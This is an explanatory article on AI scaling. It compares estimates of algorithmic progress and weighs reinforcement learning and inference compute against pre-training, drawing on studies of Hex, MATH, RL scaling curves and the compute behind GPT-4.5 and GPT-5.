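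Normalisation before each block seems to help more as models get larger. Lourie and colleagues found this after thoroughly tuning models of different sizes. Gundlach and colleagues treated the four newer transformer components, including this one, as having the same value at every scale. Yet their modern transformer has a slightly steeper curve, with an exponent of 0.093 instead of 0.089. If the published curves are extended to the 2023 budget, the combined gain from the four components is a factor of about 2, compared with 1.2 at 10¹⁷ operations. That is a small change over five orders of magnitude, and the estimate is rough because the exponents are rounded.

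### Estimates from benchmark scores

Loss on Wikipedia articles reflects only pre-training, and developers now judge models mainly by benchmarks. A benchmark is useful for only a short time, because early models all fail it and later ones all come close to full marks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks into one scale. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark is

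score = σ(s × (K − H)),

where K is the model's capability, H is the benchmark's difficulty, s is a slope for each benchmark and σ is the standard S-shaped function. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above it scores 73%. Two models that never took the same test are still comparable if other models link their benchmarks. The team fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models. On the resulting scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

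They then related capability to training compute:

K = k × ln C + b,

where b stands for the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they used three families of Llama models from Meta, because models within a family share the same methods and data. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. Capability at the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year in total, so better methods account for slightly more than half of the improvement.

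The result depends heavily on k. The first two Llama families give yearly factors of about 5 and 4, while Llama 3.1, with a k of 0.12, gives 20. Including the uncertainty in each family widens the range to 1 to 50. The formula also assumes that k never changes, and Ho, Denain and colleagues did not have enough data to test whether progress is faster at larger scale.

The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits a line through the most compute-efficient models of their time and estimates that the training compute needed to match an existing capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025.

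| Estimate | What it compares | Yearly fall in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Whitfill's rough correction to Ho and colleagues' estimate | Loss, with a higher exponent for data | 1.1-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Reconstructed gain over LSTMs | 2.1-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss of models published from 2012 to 2023 | 3-fold |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Benchmark scores of the most capable models | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
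| MIRI | Most compute-efficient models, 2023 to 2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each estimate includes. The two based on benchmarks count post-training, which the estimates based on loss leave out. Training compute also excludes the extra compute that reasoning models use for each answer. Later models may also score higher because their developers tuned them to popular benchmarks or because test questions leaked into the training text.

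The estimates also depend on the choice of models. When Ho, Denain and colleagues followed the models with the best methods for their date instead of the most capable ones, their central estimate rose from 6 to 9. MIRI makes a similar choice by drawing its line through the most efficient models. Epoch AI adds that relaxing some statistical assumptions can change an estimate by almost a factor of ten, and that better data may account for most of the progress.

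### Progress without more compute

These differences matter most for forecasts of what would happen if compute stopped growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) contrasts two simple models. In the usual one, capability is A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. In the other, an extreme case of dependence on scale, it is

capability = min(A, T) × T.

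Suppose T stays at 100 while A rises from 10 to 1,000. In the usual model, capability rises from 1,000 to 100,000. In the second, it rises from 1,000 to 10,000 and stops when A reaches 100, because further improvements have no effect without more compute. The paper treats Gundlach and colleagues' results as conclusive evidence against the usual model, but they are extrapolated from networks with at most 29 million parameters, so they aren't conclusive.

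Some forecasts multiply growth in compute by a separate yearly gain from algorithms. If even part of that measured gain comes from using existing methods at larger compute budgets, slower growth in compute would reduce both factors.

A shortage of compute could also make new methods harder to find. In a review published by Epoch AI, researchers at the University of Chicago found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Barnett found that half of 36 pre-training innovations needed no more compute than training GPT-2, which is consistent with the review if those innovations were mostly minor. A method that does worse than the standard one in small models but better in large ones would be the hardest to discover, because a developer who tests only small models would reject it.

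## Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning compared with pre-training

Since late 2024, developers have put much of their additional compute into reinforcement learning and inference rather than pre-training. The reinforcement learning trains models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. The extra compute at inference lets a model write out a long chain of reasoning or attempt a problem many times.

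In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model writes several solutions to a problem, and a checker gives each one a reward, such as +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The training procedure subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward. If 4 of 16 solutions are right, the average is −0.5, so each right solution gets 1.5 and each wrong one gets −0.5. The procedure makes the tokens of the right solutions more probable and those of the wrong ones less probable. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore needs problems that the model already solves some of the time.

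### Trading training compute for inference

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) gave an early estimate of how much inference compute extra training can replace. Jones trained about 200 networks to play Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The networks learned by playing against themselves and searched ahead before each move. On a 9 × 9 board, a network trained with ten times the compute needed about one fifteenth as much search compute to play equally well. Jones was surprised that one could replace the other so easily, and his explanation was that search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

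*Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) repeated the Hex experiment and found that the exchange rate between training and search depends on playing strength. Weak players needed about 40 times as much search to make up for a tenfold cut in training. Near perfect play, 40 times as much training reduced the search needed by a factor of only about 13. The paper also reviewed other techniques and estimated how far developers could trade training compute for inference compute, or the reverse, in language models of GPT-4's generation.

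| Task | Increase in compute per answer | Reduction in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that need no specific facts or narrow skills | 10 to 100 times | about 10 times |
| Tasks that involve step-by-step reasoning or split into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | about 100 times |
| Coding and formal proofs, with many attempts and a cheap check | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

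Such large increases are feasible for a single answer because one answer takes roughly the square root of the training compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations uses about 10¹² to produce an answer, so a millionfold increase raises that to 10¹⁸, a millionth of the training run. A million such answers would use as much compute as the training run. Villalobos and Atkinson therefore expected companies to sell cheap versions of their models widely and keep the uses that need the most compute for themselves or a few customers.

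Reasoning models seem to trade training compute for inference compute at a similar rate. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compares how many tokens models need to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. One group of models needed 111,300 tokens, and a group with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million, or 14 times as many. The difference in inference compute is probably less than 14 times, because models with less training compute tend to be smaller and use less compute per token.

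### A small model against one 14 times larger

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared a version of Google's PaLM 2 with a model about 14 times as large on MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition problems. The smaller model used its extra compute either to search among partial solutions, guided by another model that scored each step, or to revise its own answers repeatedly.

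For a fair comparison, both models need the same total compute for training and use. Suppose the larger model has M times as many parameters, and each would normally train on D_train tokens and write D_use tokens over its lifetime. By the usual counts of 6N operations per training token and 2N per token in use, the totals match if the small model multiplies its compute per answer by

M + 3 × (D_train / D_use) × (M − 1).

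The small model's compute allowance per answer shrinks as people use the models more, because the compute saved in training is spread over more answers. The last column below uses this formula with M = 14.

| Expected use | Tokens written per training token | Compute the small model can spend per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.16 | 258 times the usual amount |
| Medium | 0.79 | 63 times |
| Heavy | 22 | 16 times |

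When the models were used lightly, the small model generally did better on easy and medium questions, and sometimes on hard ones. The larger model was usually better with heavy use or on hard questions. On the hardest questions, extra inference helped the small model very little. Snell and colleagues concluded that pre-training and inference compute are not "1-to-1 'exchangeable'".

The best way to spend inference compute depended on the difficulty of the question. Easy questions benefited most from a single series of revisions, while hard ones often needed a mix of revisions and fresh attempts. By choosing the method according to difficulty, the team matched the usual approach of picking the best of many independent answers with as little as a quarter of the compute. But the team did not count the compute for the 2,048 attempts per question it used to estimate difficulty. The larger model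 was also easier to beat because it gave only one answer per question and was trained on no more text than the small one.

Later work found even larger effects on similar problems. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), a model with a billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, after the researchers chose the best search method for it. At 2N operations per token, the small model can write about 405 solutions with the compute the large model needs for one. The best method again depended on the model, the scoring system and the difficulty. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, tested eight open models with 7 billion to 235 billion parameters and also found that no method was always best. For a given type of model, though, the best achievable result kept improving as inference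 compute increased.

### A scaling curve for reinforcement learning

In 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. This training made extra inference compute more useful. OpenAI plotted o1's accuracy on AIME mathematics problems against reinforcement-learning compute and, separately, against inference compute. In both charts, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of compute, but OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes and gave no details of the training.

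Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), from Meta and several universities, published a study of such curves in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. Their experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). Most of the runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. The researchers held back 1,000 of these for testing, and the model attempted each one 16 times after every 100 updates. In a typical run, 64 of the 80 chips generated solutions and the other 16 updated the parameters, so most of the hardware was doing inference even during training.

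They fitted the average share of correct answers, R, with

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B),

where C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the rise is. On a logarithmic compute axis the curve is S-shaped. It rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off at A.

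When C is much larger than C_mid, the formula becomes approximately

R(C) ≈ A − (A − R₀) × (C_mid / C)^B,

which is a power law that approaches a ceiling, just as the Chinchilla formula approaches the irreducible loss. But the exponents are very different. In the team's largest run B was 1.70, so at ten times C_mid only 2% of the total gain remains. Ten times the pre-training compute removes only about a third of the reducible loss under the corrected Chinchilla formula. With a fixed model, recipe and set of problems, reinforcement learning approaches its limit much sooner.

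The largest run used 100,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues fitted the S-curve to the results between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, and it predicted a ceiling of 64.5%. The run levelled off near 65%. A power law fitted to the same points predicted a ceiling of 100%. When they started both fits at 5,000 GPU-hours, the power law's ceiling fell to 74%, while the S-curve's stayed at 64.5%.

This forecast succeeded, but it covered only a twofold increase in compute. For a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, the team fitted a curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and predicted the results up to 45,000. OpenAI's earlier forecast of GPT-4's coding ability spanned a roughly thousandfold increase in compute. The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems, so the curve doesn't directly predict performance on other tasks, though AIME scores rose along with the test scores.

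The ceiling depends on the recipe. The chips that generate solutions and those that update the model calculate slightly different probabilities. Using more precise arithmetic in the last layer reduced this mismatch and, in an early version of the recipe, raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Longer solutions and larger batches slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling, so a developer who compared recipes only in short runs could pick the worse one. Most other changes mainly affected the speed of improvement. Removing the components of the final recipe one at a time hardly changed the ceiling, which suggests that several of them fix the same problems.

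### An S-curve or a straight line

Most developers stop reinforcement learning well before it levels off, according to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026). That study compares the S-curve with a simpler formula that several teams adopted in 2026, in which the score rises by a fixed amount each time compute is multiplied by some constant:

R(C) = R₀ + b × log(C / C_ref).

Here b is the slope and C_ref is a reference budget. Both formulas fitted the training results almost perfectly. Extrapolations to twice the compute were reliable for mathematics and the average over all tasks, but less reliable for coding and planning, where the training results were noisier.

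A twofold extrapolation is hardly enough to distinguish the formulas. As an example, we can compare the S-curve of a hypothetical model that starts at 25%, has a ceiling of 65% and a B of 1.70 to its tangent at the midpoint.

| Compute relative to the midpoint | S-curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 45% |
| 2 times | 56% | 57% |
| 4 times | 62% | 69% |
| 10 times | 64% | 84% |

They differ by about one point at twice the compute and by 20 points at ten times the compute. A good fit to past results doesn't show that the curve is still far from its ceiling, so a developer planning a tenfold increase needs other evidence of that.

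### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and the pause in pre-training

Developers turned to these methods as reports of trouble with pre-training appeared. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, an article from late 2024, summarises what anonymous employees of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had told the press. OpenAI's next large model, Orion, had matched GPT-4 after a quarter of its training, but the finished model improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Google's next Gemini model had fallen short of expectations, and Anthropic had delayed Claude 3.5 Opus. One suggested cause was a shortage of good new text. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied, "There is no wall", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei said he saw no sign of levelling off.

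GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025 and disappointed many people. OpenAI had trained it on several clusters of chips because no single cluster was large enough, and its tokens cost 10 to 15 times as much as GPT-4o's, according to the reference page *GPT 4.5*. Josh You of Epoch AI told the news site Transformer that he believed OpenAI considered the model worse at coding than a smaller one from Anthropic.

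A model can disappoint people and still improve as much as scaling trends predict. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* uses eight Llama 3 models to estimate how benchmark scores rise with compute. Meta released these models within eight months and probably trained them with similar methods. If GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, as the essay assumes, its scores were on or above the trend. OpenAI had previously increased training compute about 100 times with each whole-numbered generation, so a tenfold increase was only half the usual step on a logarithmic scale. This comparison is better evidence about scaling than the reaction at launch, though it relies on another company's models and on outsiders' estimates of compute.

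Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, was the first GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor. Until then, most language models had used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that the new reasoning techniques help as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. In its illustration, a developer could therefore cut pre-training spending from $200 million to $20 million and still spend $2 million on post-training.

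OpenAI could in principle have applied the techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks this would have needed more time, experiments and training problems than the company had, while rivals were ahead in coding and customers were waiting for GPT-5. Transformer also cites a shortage of chips. OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025, by You's estimate, and a run of 10²⁷ operations, the next step in the old pattern, would have used at least 200,000 of them for months.

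Post-training could grow quickly without adding much to total training compute only while it was small. If it starts at 1% of pre-training compute and grows tenfold every four months, a rate Epoch AI cites, it equals pre-training after eight months. Another tenfold increase would then raise total training compute more than fivefold. For this reason, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5, while Josh You expected no training run of 10²⁷ operations before 2027.

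OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The release alone doesn't show whether pre-training has started growing again, because a better model could have come from any of these routes. Answering that would require the model's training compute, which OpenAI withheld even for GPT-4. Scale alone also did not put xAI clearly ahead. Its Grok 4 had more pre-training than any earlier model, Transformer reports, but was not clearly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

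### Why a capability index cannot separate the routes

Ho, Denain and colleagues combine many benchmarks into one index to measure how fast models are improving overall. GPT-5 scored 1.05 units higher than GPT-4 on this index. The researchers attribute 0.168 units of the gain to each e-fold (about 2.7-fold) increase in training compute and the rest to better methods.

Most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI. If GPT-5 used exactly three times as much, the extra compute would account for 0.168 × ln 3, or 0.18 units, and the remaining 0.87 would count as better methods. That remainder would include cleaner text and better network designs, but also the effects of reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Longer reasoning takes far more compute per answer, none of which appears in the formula.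 An index could therefore rise at the same rate whether a developer found a more efficient way to train or let the model write a hundred times as many tokens.

To separate the effects of pre-training, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, a researcher would have to vary the amount of each and test every combination. Comparing released models can't replace this experiment, because developers usually change all three at once.

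### Who pays for longer reasoning

A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its users, but longer reasoning adds to the cost of every answer. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, argues that most of the future gains from reasoning models will require spending more on each answer. His main evidence is the pair of charts for o1, in which accuracy rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times the inference compute, but from about 33% to 66% with 100 times the reinforcement learning compute. The slope for reinforcement learning is roughly half as steep, so Ord concludes that it would take about 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute to match the gain from 100 times the inference compute.

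This number depends on how one reads the charts. If accuracy rises by a steady 33 points for each hundredfold increase in compute, a gain of 60 points takes about 4,000 times the compute. If accuracy follows its usual S-curve, the same gain takes about 11,000 times the compute. Reinforcement learning appears to need a lot of compute in either case, and Ord argues that it delivered such fast progress only because developers started from very little. For example, reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 3.75% as much compute as pre-training, according to Khatri and colleagues. They also report that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and its successor o3.

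Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts part of this argument. For tasks a model can already solve with more thinking, extra inference often seems a better use of compute than extra reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also lets models do new tasks, largely by making longer outputs useful, so those tasks take a lot of inference compute at first.

The reply is that the cost will not last. In April 2025, o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to solve about 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics. In December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million to solve the same share. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI roughly estimates that such costs generally fall 5- to 10-fold a year, as smaller models learn from larger ones, models reason more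 concisely and hardware improves. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years. Epoch AI warns that the trend may be partly specific to benchmarks, because small models trained to imitate large ones do unusually well on them.

Epoch AI also doubts the figure of 10,000, which comes from a few points on charts without numbers. In Khatri and colleagues' comparison of recipes, the best one improved more than twice as fast with compute as a standard one, so newer methods may have made reinforcement learning much more efficient since o1. But the study also found that each recipe has a ceiling, which it reaches sooner if it improves faster.

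The two sides partly answer different questions. As Epoch AI says, a user who wants last year's performance will pay much less for it, but a user who always wants the best model may keep paying high prices because each new frontier model starts out expensive. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord asks whether this is already happening as AI agents complete longer tasks.

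A reply from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, compares the cost of using a model with the cost of paying a person to do the same task. It found that this ratio, measured at the task length each frontier model completes half the time, had not risen from one model to the next. Even with spending on AI capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the length of task that models could complete doubled about every three months. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* explains that an agent will use more tokens on a ten-hour job than on a one-hour job, just as a person would need more hours. Longer reasoning makes AI less competitive with people only if its cost grows faster than the length of the task. This is a strong answer to the worry about agents, though it doesn't show that reinforcement learning itself gives good returns.

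### Scale spent elsewhere

Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning can replace some pre-training, mostly on tasks that involve reasoning. Zhang and colleagues saw the best mathematics scores for a given amount of pre-training keep rising, and found no clear sign that leaked questions had inflated frontier models' scores on the 2025 AIME. But developers can exchange training compute for inference compute over only a few orders of magnitude, according to Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*, with diminishing returns beyond that.

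A stronger pre-trained model also gains more from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Llama 4 Scout surpassed the score of Khatri and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute, and had a much higher ceiling. Snell and colleagues' small model gained little from extra inference compute on problems far beyond its ability.

Total compute has meanwhile kept growing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, even though GPT-5, released in 2025, had a smaller final training run than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of the company's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving users.
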